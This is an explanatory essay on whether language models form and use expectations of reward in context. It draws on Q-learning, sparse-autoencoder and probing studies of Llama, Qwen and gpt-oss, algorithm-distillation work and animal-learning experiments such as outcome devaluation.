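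A direction that works well for decoding may work badly for steering. In small tests, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction to raise a model's success rate, and none had a consistent effect on new questions. One adapter, trained with rewards, did well during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

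### Errors about what comes next

The Rescorla-Wagner rule compares a reward with the reward expected at that moment. In many tasks, however, an action earns nothing by itself and pays off only through what it makes possible later. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, extends the rule to such cases:

δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The reward is r, the next situation is s′, and the maximum is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. The learner then corrects its estimate as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with α as the learning rate:

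Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × δ

Researchers call this method Q-learning. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the method becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

Suppose a player chooses left or right twice. Going left at the start leads to an apple and no points, and going right at the apple gives 9 points. The player expects 5 points from going right at the apple, the most it expects from any move there, and 0 from going left at the start. With γ at 0.99, the first move gives an error of 0 + 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95. With α at 0.1, the value of going left at the start rises to about 0.5, although the move earned nothing. The second move ends the game, so its error is 9 − 5 = 4, and the value of going right at the apple rises to 5.4.

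### Llama 3 70B in a two-step game

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 70B on a game with two choices per episode. The first choice led to an apple or an orange and always earned 0 points. The second earned points that depended on the route, with no randomness. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with past episodes recorded in its context, and did not write out any reasoning. The researchers describe the model as trained only to predict the next token, which makes the result more relevant to pretraining than most of the bandit experiments, which used fine-tuned models.

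Llama earned clearly more than chance and often found the best route, whereas the version with 8 billion weights stayed near chance. The researchers then fitted rules to Llama's choices and scored each rule by its negative log-likelihood, where lower means a better fit. Q-learning scored 2,729, a short-sighted version with γ at 0 scored 2,864, and a rule that only repeated earlier choices scored 5,745. Q-learning's advantage over the short-sighted version was statistically reliable (p = 0.001) but small, at about one and a half percentage points in the probability that the rule assigns to a typical choice.

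The repetition rule was a weak comparison because it fitted worse than chance. Demircan and colleagues suggest that future work add a preference for repetition to the Q-learning rule, which would measure more fairly how much Llama copies.

Llama also had help with exploration, because a program made random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. With only four possible routes, there was an 87% chance that these episodes included the best one. Llama could then have done well by finding the highest score in the record and repeating that route. The researchers tested a rule that does this, but Q-learning fitted better.

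### The feature in block 34

To look for the TD error itself, Demircan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the 80 blocks, using activations from the word just before each choice. The activations came from the ordinary game and from versions where the rewards or routes changed halfway through. The feature most correlated with the fitted Q-learner's TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Other features correlated with the Q-values.

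A correlation of 0.58 means that the error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. This is substantial, although a search through the active features of 80 blocks was likely to find some correlation. The researchers also averaged the learner's error over the last four moves, because a transformer can attend to several moves at once. The feature therefore tracks a smoothed error that is present before the next choice, and may not reflect a comparison that the network makes as it processes each reward.

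The versions with a change halfway through offer more specific evidence. In the paper's example runs, the feature jumped when the game started to give unexpected rewards, and also when a choice started to lead to the other fruit. The size of the reward could explain the jump at unexpected rewards. It cannot explain the jump at the change of fruit, because that happened on the first move, which always earned 0. That jump could still reflect the value of the new situation, or just the unexpected word "orange" where "apple" had always appeared.

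The researchers then set the TD feature to zero before each choice. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing a different feature in the same block, the one least correlated with the TD error, did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 made features in later blocks correlate much less with both Q-values and TD errors.

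The lesion is the strongest evidence so far that something related to reward inside a language model affects its choices, but it does not show that the feature encodes a prediction error. Removing a feature that tracks recent rewards would also make the model perform worse, and so might removing any feature that is active when the model chooses. The control feature, chosen for its low correlation, may have carried little information. A better control would be an equally active feature that tracks reward but not prediction error.

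The direction of the effect would be even more informative. If the feature acts as a prediction error, raising it should make Llama repeat the last action, and reversing it should make Llama switch. The main tests measured the damage to performance and to later correlations, which does not show whether Llama's preferences moved in the predicted direction.

### Predicting another learner's moves

In a second task, Llama predicted the next moves of 50 Q-learning programs instead of choosing its own. Demircan and colleagues had the programs navigate a grid of 25 squares, where they earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every other step. Llama read each program's earlier moves and rewards, and its predictions improved as this record grew. It could have improved just by learning the usual route, so the researchers also tested it on the same moves with random rewards. Llama predicted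 the moves better with the true rewards.

Two further versions of the record make the role of reward less clear. Leaving out the rewards made no difference while the programs were still exploring, and later lowered the probability that Llama gave to the correct move by no more than about 7 percentage points. Swapping the plus and minus signs did less harm than leaving the rewards out. If Llama had estimated how much reward each move would bring, the swapped signs should have misled it badly, because the reward was now minus one for reaching the goal and plus one for every other step. The step onto the goal still had a different reward from all the others, so Llama may have used the rewards largely as a marker of where the goal was.

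Sparse autoencoders again found features that resembled the learner's quantities. The features correlated more with the Q-values of the program that had made the moves than with those of a learner trained on the random rewards. Zeroing four features from four later blocks, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, made Llama's predictions much worse, while zeroing control features hardly affected them.

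The rule that repeats the best episode predicted Llama's behaviour on this small grid about as well as Q-learning did. To tell the two apart, the researchers used a grid of 49 squares and a new starting point in each episode. The repeating rule then fell to roughly chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. This rules out simple copying of the best episode but not planning, since the prompt gave the coordinates of every position. A model that had located the goal could head towards it without learning a value for each square.

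In this task, any expected values inside Llama are part of its model of another agent. Llama might use the same values for its own choices, but the experiment did not test that. The two-step game also has this problem to some extent, because its prompt told Llama that it was an optimal reinforcement learning agent, which could have led it to imitate one.

### Prediction errors without rewards

The third experiment contained no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words produced by a random walk around a hidden network of 15 words. The words formed three groups of five, with few links between the groups. Each word had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy in predicting the next word was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%.

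Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with two methods of learning the network of words. One counts how often each word follows another, and the other uses TD errors to learn which words tend to come up over the next several steps. Llama's features correlated more strongly with the TD method (0.62 against 0.49), and the difference was larger for the error signals (0.60 against 0.18). Zeroing the feature that best matched the TD error lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

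The researchers see this as support for a general learning method inside the network, which might help a language model predict text by tracking what is likely to come later. The result also makes a TD error weaker evidence that the model expects reward. If similar errors appear when the model predicts a list of ordinary words, an error feature in a game may relate to predicting the text as a whole, including the points. An expectation of reward would have to treat points differently from other words, by making the actions that lead to points more likely.

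### Gemma and Qwen

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses with Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B. In the grid and word tasks, the findings closely matched those for Llama. In the two-step game, both models played worse than Llama, and the learning rules described their choices less accurately, but the models' features correlated with the learner's quantities about as strongly as Llama's did.

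This last result suggests that such features are common in large models, but also that they can be present in a model that makes little use of them. No other group appears to have published a replication. In the games used with all three models, the same move always had the same result, so no model had to average over noisy rewards as a bandit player does. Because the researchers trained the autoencoders on the tasks themselves, we don't know whether the same feature would track prediction errors in an unrelated game.

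### Attention to high and low scores

Song and colleagues looked at a different part of the network, the attention heads. In each block of a transformer, these heads determine how much information each token takes from every earlier one. If a model uses the scores of its past attempts, some heads might draw more on the attempts that scored well.

The researchers tested this with Qwen3-32B on the creative writing task from their main experiments. For each of 100 writing problems, they made two prompts from the same five earlier attempts. Every attempt had a reward of 1 in the first prompt and a random reward of 1 or 10 in the second. They measured each head's attention to each attempt in both prompts, subtracted the first measurement from the second, and correlated the difference with the random reward.

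Of the 2,048 attention heads in the last 32 layers, 597 had a statistically significant correlation between attention and reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to attempts marked 10 and 348 to attempts marked 1. The heads must have responded to the reward labels, because the texts were identical in both prompts and the rewards were unrelated to the quality of the writing.

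However, the heads may have responded to the labels only as numerals. Every label in the comparison prompt was 1, so only the 10s differed from it. A head that reacts to any unusual number would pass this test. Putting the same numbers after "Attempt length" instead of "Reward" would show whether the meaning of the label mattered.

We also can't infer much about the size of the effect from the count of 597. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. Song and colleagues don't report switching these heads off, so we don't know whether the heads contributed to better writing. The finding still helps us interpret the experiments with false scores, because a network may register those scores even when they make no difference to the model's answers.

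### A good value and a worse choice

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, measured the gap between representing a value and using it. They tested two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, the model had to cross a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles, seeing only the neighbouring squares. The other task was WebShop, the simulated shop from the Reflexion experiments.

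The researchers first defined how good each action was. In the grid, they used the length of the shortest path to the goal after the move, based on the part of the map seen so far. In the shop, they had the model continue 40 times after clicking on a product and averaged the final rewards. They then trained linear probes to recover the ranking of the actions from the network's activations, and compared the probe's top-ranked action with the one the model chose. The table gives the percentage of decisions in each category.

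| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, gpt-oss-20b | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Shop, gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

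In the grid, the probe could identify the best move in nearly all the cases where the model chose a worse one. Many of these errors occurred while the model was looping back and forth between the same squares. The 7-billion-parameter model looped this way on 81% of the maps and reached the goal on 13%.

A probe has an advantage over the model because researchers trained it on the right answers, while nobody trained the model on this task. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. If the activations represent the obstacles and the direction of the goal, the probe could often pick the best move from a weighted sum of these, even if the network never computes a value. The probes ranked moves correctly where the goal lay behind a known obstacle and simple distance was misleading. This suggests that the network represents more than the rough direction of the goal, but a probe fitted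 to the visible map would be a stricter comparison than distance.

The interventions suggest that representing a value is distinct from using it. Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' preferences. Luo and colleagues then measured how the activations normally change when one action becomes better than another, such as when a square on the map changes from free to blocked. Adding that change in the later layers shifted the models' preferences more reliably, while random changes of the same size did not.

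The researchers combined the two methods, using the probe to pick an action and the second kind of steering to push the model towards it. In the grid, the smaller Qwen model's success rate rose from 14% to 30% and the larger one's from 59% to 68%. Part of this improvement may have come from the researchers also replacing moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move. In the shop, the larger model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. A trained probe picked the better action in these runs, so the gains show that adjusting value-related activations can change the model's choices.

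None of these values came from reward feedback. In the grid, the model could work out the best move from the map and the goal without receiving any reward, and in the shop the reward arrived only after the purchase. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes something similar, neurons whose activity predicts whether a line of reasoning will succeed. A planner can form such expectations of success in a situation it has never tried. The failure to act on the values is still relevant to in-context learning, because a model could also fail to use values it learned from rewards.

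### A changing favourite in gpt-oss-20b

Guiomar and colleagues asked whether a model's activations change during a game as a fitted rule predicts. In the game, the player presses buttons to find the one that most often turns red. The rule sets how much weight the player gives to early and late evidence and how strictly the player's choices follow that evidence. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b appeared to give early evidence too much weight, but at high effort it weighed early and late evidence almost equally.

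The researchers recorded activations in 50 games at each level of effort, averaging them over the last five tokens of reasoning in every round. Linear probes predicted the model's choice of button with an R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained at one level of effort failed almost completely when tested at the other.

They then followed one game in detail. The evidence first favoured button C and shifted to button A at about round 11. At high effort, the activations were closest to the average for C until round 12, then briefly closest to B, and settled near A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near C for the whole game. Both patterns matched the fitted rule.

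These probes decode which button the model will press, not how likely that button is to be right. By the last five tokens of its reasoning, a model has often already written its choice, so the probe may partly be detecting the written letter. The detailed analysis used layer 1, near the input, where activations depend heavily on the words themselves. The probes' failure to transfer between levels of effort is some evidence against this explanation, unless reasoning at the two levels tends to end in different words. The researchers note that the evidence is correlational. Even a decoded probability would not be an expectation of reward, because red lights earn nothing in this game.

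### From measurements to the four criteria

The table compares these measurements with the four criteria for a reward expectancy.

| Study | Concerns a particular action | Built from reward feedback | Compared with the result | Guides later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues, two-step game | Yes, through the Q-values | Probably | Suggestive evidence | Yes, for one feature related to error |
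| Song and colleagues | Concerns past attempts, not an estimate for the next | The heads respond to reward labels | Not tested | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | Not tested | Often not, without steering |
| Guiomar and colleagues | Decodes the choice, not its value | No, from evidence without reward | Not tested | Correlation only |

Only the two-step game bears on all four. Its weakest point is the comparison, because the recorded feature might track the reward, the value of a situation or surprise at a word instead of prediction error. An experimenter could separate reward from error with two records in which the last pull of arm B gives 5 points. B has usually given 2 points in the first record and 8 in the second, so the same reward is 3 points better than expected in the first and 3 points worse in the second. A feature for reward size would respond equally to both, and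 a feature for surprise would respond to the size of the difference but not its direction.

A feature for prediction error should respond in opposite ways to the good and bad surprises, or a separate feature should respond to each. Adding the response to the good surprise while the model reads a third record should then make it choose B more often, and adding the response to the bad surprise should make it choose B less often. A model that averages the whole record would not need a separate error signal, and adding these responses should not shift its choices in the same way.

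## Whether imitating a learner is a way of learning

A sceptic can accept that models often choose better after feedback and still deny that they expect any reward. The argument runs as follows:

1. What a language model does after feedback is a predicted continuation of the text.
2. A system that only predicts text forms no expectation of reward.
3. So a change in behaviour after feedback is no sign of such an expectation.

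The first premise describes a pretrained model accurately. It fits a fine-tuned model less well, because that model's probabilities no longer estimate how existing texts continue. But this does little to answer the sceptic, since a fine-tuned model could be generally helpful and still not change its behaviour in response to the rewards in its context.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because rewards in a context are also text. Suppose a record contains lines such as "Machine B paid 1". After the words "Machine B paid", the model assigns probabilities to "1" and "0". If it assigns 0.7 to "1" and 0.3 to "0", it forecasts an average payout of 0.7. This forecast is about a particular action, and if it rises after wins and falls after losses, it comes from feedback. A good text predictor must therefore form expectations of reward in this narrow sense. But the model chooses between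 A and B at a different point in the text, and may do so without using this forecast.

### Imitating a whole history of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested whether a network can learn to learn by imitation alone. They ran reinforcement learning programs on many tasks and saved the full histories, from the first clumsy attempts to the competent later ones. A transformer then read stretches of these histories and predicted each next action. Training minimised:

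loss = −Σ log P(next action | history so far)

This formula doesn't score the transformer on the reward it earns. But the programs improve over each history, so to predict their actions accurately, the transformer must infer what a slightly better player would do next.

The researchers then froze the weights and let the transformer act in new tasks, with its own actions and rewards filling the context. In one task, it had to find an invisible goal in a 9-by-9 room. In a harder version, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. The transformer improved with experience in both tasks and came close to the best possible play.

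A stricter test used a ten-armed bandit in which the reward was usually under the odd-numbered arms during training and under the even-numbered arms during the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated, which it could not have done by only memorising where rewards tended to be in training.

Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on expert play alone, without showing how the experts had learned. In most tasks, this network did not learn from its rewards. When the researchers put the record of a half-trained player into the context, it continued at about that player's level, while the network trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. The context also had to be long enough to show improvement. The network began to learn when the context covered about one episode, and its play became nearly optimal when the context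 covered two to four.

The transformer could learn faster than the program it imitated. When the researchers kept only every tenth episode of a program's history, the transformer imitated a learner that improved in larger steps than the program had. It had therefore learned something more general than the program's exact sequence of moves.

This shows that a system trained only to predict can learn from reward. The network may not have estimated values, though, because in a room with a fixed goal, a player can find the reward once by chance and then return to the same square.

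### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the best action for a task rather than to imitate a learner. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer bases its prediction on a record of actions and rewards, which may come from random play. The researchers created the training tasks, so they knew the best actions.

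In bandits with five arms, the transformer's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained it to explore. Its exploration came from its uncertainty about which arm was best. Suppose the record makes it 70% likely that arm B is best and 30% likely that arm A is. The most accurate predictor gives those probabilities, and a program that draws actions from them will try A 30% of the time, as Thompson sampling does. As the evidence grows, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and the program explores less. A program that always took the most probable action would lose this exploration, much as Llama did at temperature 0.

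Lee and colleagues proved that their method is equivalent to posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to multi-step tasks. The proof assumes that the transformer fits its training distribution exactly, and that the player who produced each record chose actions using only what it had observed. For multi-step tasks, the proof also requires a slightly different training procedure.

The transformer could outperform the algorithm that produced its training records. In one experiment, the records came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored a linear pattern in the rewards. The transformer learned to exploit the pattern and nearly matched an algorithm designed to use it.

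However, the probability that an arm is best is not an estimate of its expected reward. Arms with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 could give the same probabilities as arms with average rewards of 0.2 and 0.1. A network can therefore learn from reward and explore well even if its output contains no expected value. It may compute one as an intermediate step, but we cannot establish that from its choices alone.

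*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this kind of training more generally. One algorithm collects the record, and another supplies the actions that the transformer is trained to predict. If the second algorithm learns from the record, a transformer that predicts its actions well enough will also behave like a learner.

### Prediction errors in a single pass

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that transformers trained on many small prediction tasks came to carry out temporal-difference learning within a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. Each layer holds an estimate, compares it with the rewards in the context and passes a corrected estimate to the next layer.

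In a simple case, there is one arm, pulls have no later consequences, and the rewards so far are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first layer starts from an estimate of 0, so its average error is 0.75. If each layer corrects half of the error, the estimate rises to 0.375 after one layer, 0.563 after two and 0.656 after three, approaching the true average of 0.75. A network like this compares reward with expectation, but it does so in each layer, using the whole record, and starts again from 0 at the next pull. A rat makes its comparison when the food arrives or fails to arrive.

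Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) proved in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that weights which carry out this procedure minimise a training loss as the number of layers goes to infinity. They assumed linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that ordinary transformers use, and a prompt that lists every possible situation with what is expected to follow it. The proof covers only predicting future reward under fixed behaviour, not choosing actions.

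In their experiments, a 30-layer network ended up with nearly the predicted weights, even when its training targets were total future rewards, which involve no temporal-difference errors. The network therefore arrived at a learning rule that it could not have imitated.

Proofs from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard softmax, so the estimate for one situation also draws on similar ones. It proves that the estimates converge if the record includes every situation and the network attends mostly to earlier visits to the situation being estimated. With a discount factor of 0.9, more than 95% of the attention must go to those visits.

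Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* that a single layer can do the same computation by running repeatedly. The network adds each new estimate to its context, and each step carries out one temporal-difference update over the record. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the length of the record. This may help explain why written reasoning improves models' use of rewards, although the steps in the proof are lists of numbers, not sentences. The proof again assumes linear attention and fixed behaviour.

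A network that chooses actions must also compare the options available next. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, proved that two layers can closely approximate Q-learning. The first layer weights the next actions by their current values, and the second corrects the estimates. A temperature setting controls how strictly the first layer favours the best action, and halving it can multiply the number of training steps by 32. The researchers fixed the format of the input, restricted which parts could attend to which, and trained the network to reproduce the correct Q-learning update.

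### Why ordinary pretraining may not be enough

The proofs show that a transformer can contain a learning rule and, in some cases, that small networks acquire one when researchers train them for it. Ordinary pretraining differs in both data and objective. The small networks are trained on thousands of neatly formatted records from closely related tasks, whereas a language model is trained on recipes, news and computer code, and most of the predictions it makes during training have nothing to do with reward.

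Much of the web also resembles the expert data that failed to produce learning in Laskin's experiments. People publish the program that works and the proof that succeeds, and usually leave out the failed attempts. Some texts, such as forum threads about bugs and transcripts of games, preserve the whole process, but nobody has worked out how much of this kind of text a general model would need. Lee and colleagues left open what their results imply for existing models, including instruction-tuned ones.

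Llama 3 70B has features resembling temporal-difference errors, which suggests that pretraining on ordinary text may produce something similar. But none of these proofs covers a large language model trained on such text.

### Recognising a player

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns from examples by working out what kind of document it is reading. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Biographies often give a nationality after a name, so the model infers this pattern and continues with "Polish". The general rule is:

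P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | pattern, prompt) × P(pattern | prompt)

The sum covers all the patterns the model has learned. As examples accumulate, one pattern gains nearly all the probability and determines the answer.

Xie and colleagues proved that the resulting predictions become optimal with enough examples. They assumed that each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and produces a word from each. They also assumed that the language model fits the training distribution exactly, and that the pattern in the prompt is among those in the training data and sufficiently distinct from the others.

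On this account, a record of rewards could lead a model to treat the text as being about someone who learns, or about someone who is bad at learning. In the earlier example of eight pulls, the player stayed with arm A through five losses, although B had won both times it was pulled. Those choices are over 4,000 times as likely from a player who usually repeats the last arm as from the softmax learner. A reader who began 99% sure that the player was the learner would end about 98% sure that it was the repeater, and would predict another pull of A.

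An accurate imitator can thus keep repeating a poor choice even when it could infer from the same record that B gives higher rewards. If the model made the early choices itself, perhaps by chance, they become evidence about the kind of player it should keep imitating. This could help explain why some models keep choosing a poor option in bandit games.

There is also some doubt about whether language models are Bayesian. If the order of the examples does not matter, a Bayesian's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next result. For example, a 60% forecast of a win could rise to 70% after a win and fall to 45% after a loss, because 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites researchers who found that language models violate this rule and concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. A model that breaks the rule can still infer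 patterns approximately.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

A model that only selects among patterns it already knows may seem to have learned nothing new. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished task recognition from task learning using 16 text classification datasets. To measure recognition, they gave the solved examples random labels, so the model could see that the task was, say, to judge film reviews, but could not learn the correct answers from the examples. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and changed which one stood for which label in every prompt.

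Task recognition worked even in small models and hardly improved with size. The smallest GPT-3 model (350 million weights) scored about 10 points above chance with random labels. Task learning improved greatly with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the ordinary correct ones. These GPT-3 models had no instruction tuning, so pretraining was enough for them to learn a new set of labels.

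In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They found that some attention heads mainly helped a model identify the set of possible labels (task recognition), while others helped it pick the correct one (task learning). Heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it overlapped much more with the first group. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

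In a bandit task, a model may recognise that the game involves slot machines, but it still has to find out which machine pays more. Pan and colleagues concede that even learning arbitrary labels could be an advanced form of recognition. The model might already have patterns for "A pays more" and "B pays more" and use the rewards to choose between them. But a Bayesian statistician also solves a bandit by weighing hypotheses that existed before the first pull. If the patterns are rich enough to describe a new task, selecting among them is a way of learning about that task.

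Label learning is still only partial support for learning from reward, because a reward for one answer may leave many others untested.

### Could shallow cues be enough?

The sceptic may reply that a model can predict learners without doing anything like what they do. A learner's later choices are usually more consistent than its early ones, and it often repeats a successful action. Using these regularities, a model could predict well by repeating whatever came before the last large number.

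Song and colleagues call their evidence a "duck test" because the model improves with experience, explores, and does worse without rewards, as a reinforcement learner would. Such a test is convincing only if simpler rules would fail it. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, also responds to reward and does worse without it.

Playing for itself is a harder test for the imitator than predicting someone else's moves, because the record then fills with its own mistakes instead of correct moves that help it predict the next one. Laskin and colleagues made the test harder still by reversing which arms are usually rewarded. In Kwon's experiments, small models often improved about as much with false scores as with true ones, which gives the sceptic some support. But stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have passed tests designed to defeat several shallow rules. How far this reply succeeds therefore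 depends on the model and the task.

No amount of success on bandit tasks can show that a model is not using some shallow rule. But a shallow rule that keeps working when rewards are noisy, arms are renamed and previously good arms become bad has to track something close to each arm's average reward, which differs little from an expected value.

### Expectations that belong to a character

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. A model can write dialogue for a hopeful gambler without being hopeful itself. On this view, an expectation of reward may belong to the character, and the model may only be predicting what that character would do.

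Their example is a game of Twenty Questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. The character played by the model claims to have had one object in mind, although the model had not selected one.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, provide evidence that fine-tuning changes this. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Across several model families, entropy was three to four times lower when a fine-tuned model continued its own text than when it read text from another source. Pretrained models showed no such gap. Among fine-tuned models, the gap was nearly absent in those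 with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

The researchers had five models read one another's answers to 20 questions to test whether some texts were simply easier to predict. Each model was more certain when reading its own answers. They also compared successive stages of OLMo 3's training. The effect first appeared after instruction tuning, and only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Later preference training extended it to other positions.

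Fine-tuned models also seem to commit to an answer earlier. In one test, the prompt asked the model to think of a food, a sport or something similar and explain why it was interesting. Over 50 runs per prompt, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B settled on far fewer topics than the pretrained version. When the researchers started its answer with a different topic, the model's entropy rose. The model could also report that someone else had written the start of its answer. When the researchers replaced its internal record of the question with one from a question about another topic, it wrongly reported that someone else had started an answer it had written freely, so it must have been comparing the answer with something stored from the question.

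This effect weakens the claim that a chatbot is only ever a detached narrator. But it also appeared when all the models played pirates or scientists, so it isn't limited to the usual assistant character, although it was strongest there. Part of the cause may be that even pretrained models become more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens. The experiments show that models process their own words differently. They used short conversations without rewards or long tasks, so they don't show that an expectation of reward belongs to the model.

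Another answer to this reply does not depend on fine-tuning. A character can move to the better arm only if the network has used the payouts to identify it. So learning has to happen, whether we attribute it to the character or to the network. Whose it is matters more for welfare, since a model might work out a character's disappointment without feeling it, much as a novelist does.

An experimenter could partly separate the two with a story about a gambler who is sure that A will soon pay, although B has been winning. If the model assigns a low probability to A winning but still writes that the gambler picks A, it represents the payouts separately from the gambler's belief. The experimenter could then have the model play in its usual role and see whether its choices follow the payouts or the gambler's belief.

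### Expecting a reward and wanting it

A model may be nearly certain that the next line will read "reward: 10" and be no more inclined to bring it about than if the line were "page: 10", just as a weather forecaster can expect rain without wanting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and changing it altered the model's certainty about what came next. But such a signal responds to any surprising word, so it would not by itself make the model prefer a pleasant surprise to an unpleasant one.

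To test whether a system pursues reward or acts only to make its text predictable, researchers can make the more rewarding option harder to predict. Suppose arm A always pays 2 and arm B pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The system would choose A if it acted only to make its text predictable, and B if it pursued reward and didn't strongly dislike risk. Many models have chosen arms that paid more but less predictably than others, so reward can influence their choices, though this influence could still come from imitating players who want reward.

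Valuing an outcome, in the functional sense, means acting in ways that depend on its current worth. Psychologists have a test for this in animals.

### Outcome devaluation

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. The rats also received a second kind without having to do anything. The experimenters then made one of the two kinds unpleasant by following it with an injection that caused nausea. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no food.

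Rats pressed the lever less if they had learned to dislike the pellets they earned by pressing than if they had learned to dislike the free ones. The rats had never received a bad pellet for pressing, so punishment could not have weakened the response. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever produced a certain food with the food's new value. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing out of habit after the food had lost its value.

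The test is stricter than the four criteria for a reward expectancy. A Rescorla-Wagner learner stores how good an action has been, but not which outcome it produces. Its estimate for the lever stays high until it presses it again and gets a bad result, so it behaves like the overtrained rats. A model could therefore fail the test and still have this simple kind of reward expectancy. Passing would show that the model expected a particular outcome and acted on its present value.

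A version for language models could use two machines. Machine A pays in red tokens and machine B in blue ones, and at first a shop gives a dollar for a token of either colour. In the record, both machines have the same number of pulls and wins. A later passage, which does not mention the machines, describes the shop refusing someone's red tokens. The model then chooses a machine several times without seeing any results. A model that copied the earlier pulls would choose each machine equally often, while one that chose by expected outcome would choose B.

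Such an experiment would have to control for several things:

- **Names and positions.** The researchers would swap the colours, the machines' names and their order between runs, because models often prefer the first option or a particular word.
- **Mention of the outcome.** The word "red" near the end of the prompt could attract or repel choices by itself. In a control version, the shop would inspect the red tokens and accept them as usual.
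- **Advice.** A sentence such as "avoid machine A" would turn the test into one of following instructions. The model should have to connect the machine to the token and the token to its value.
- **Direction.** In some runs, red tokens should become more valuable, so that a general tendency to leave anything linked with bad news could not explain the result.
- **Imitation.** In another version, the player in the text would not know that the shop had changed its policy. An imitator should then keep dividing the player's choices evenly, even though the network has read the news.

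A model would still differ from the rats because it can reread the record after the news about the shop. It might connect A with red tokens only then, without having expected anything earlier. In an open model, researchers could look for the connection in activations from before the news, because later text cannot affect those activations in the usual kind of language model.

Flipping the scores in a record is a different test from devaluation, because it changes the evidence about how good each action was, while devaluation changes only what the outcome is worth.

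### What frustration would require

The American psychologist Abram Amsel developed a theory of what happens when an animal expects a reward and does not get it. In a 1952 experiment, he and Jacqueline Roussel trained rats to run down one alley to a box of food and then down a second alley to another. Later they left the first box empty on half of the runs. The rats ran faster in the second alley after finding the first box empty.

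The rats might have been livelier because they had not just eaten. Allan Wagner, who later helped devise the Rescorla-Wagner rule, tested this with rats that had never found food in the first box. These rats did not speed up in the same way, so the effect depended on an earlier expectation of food.

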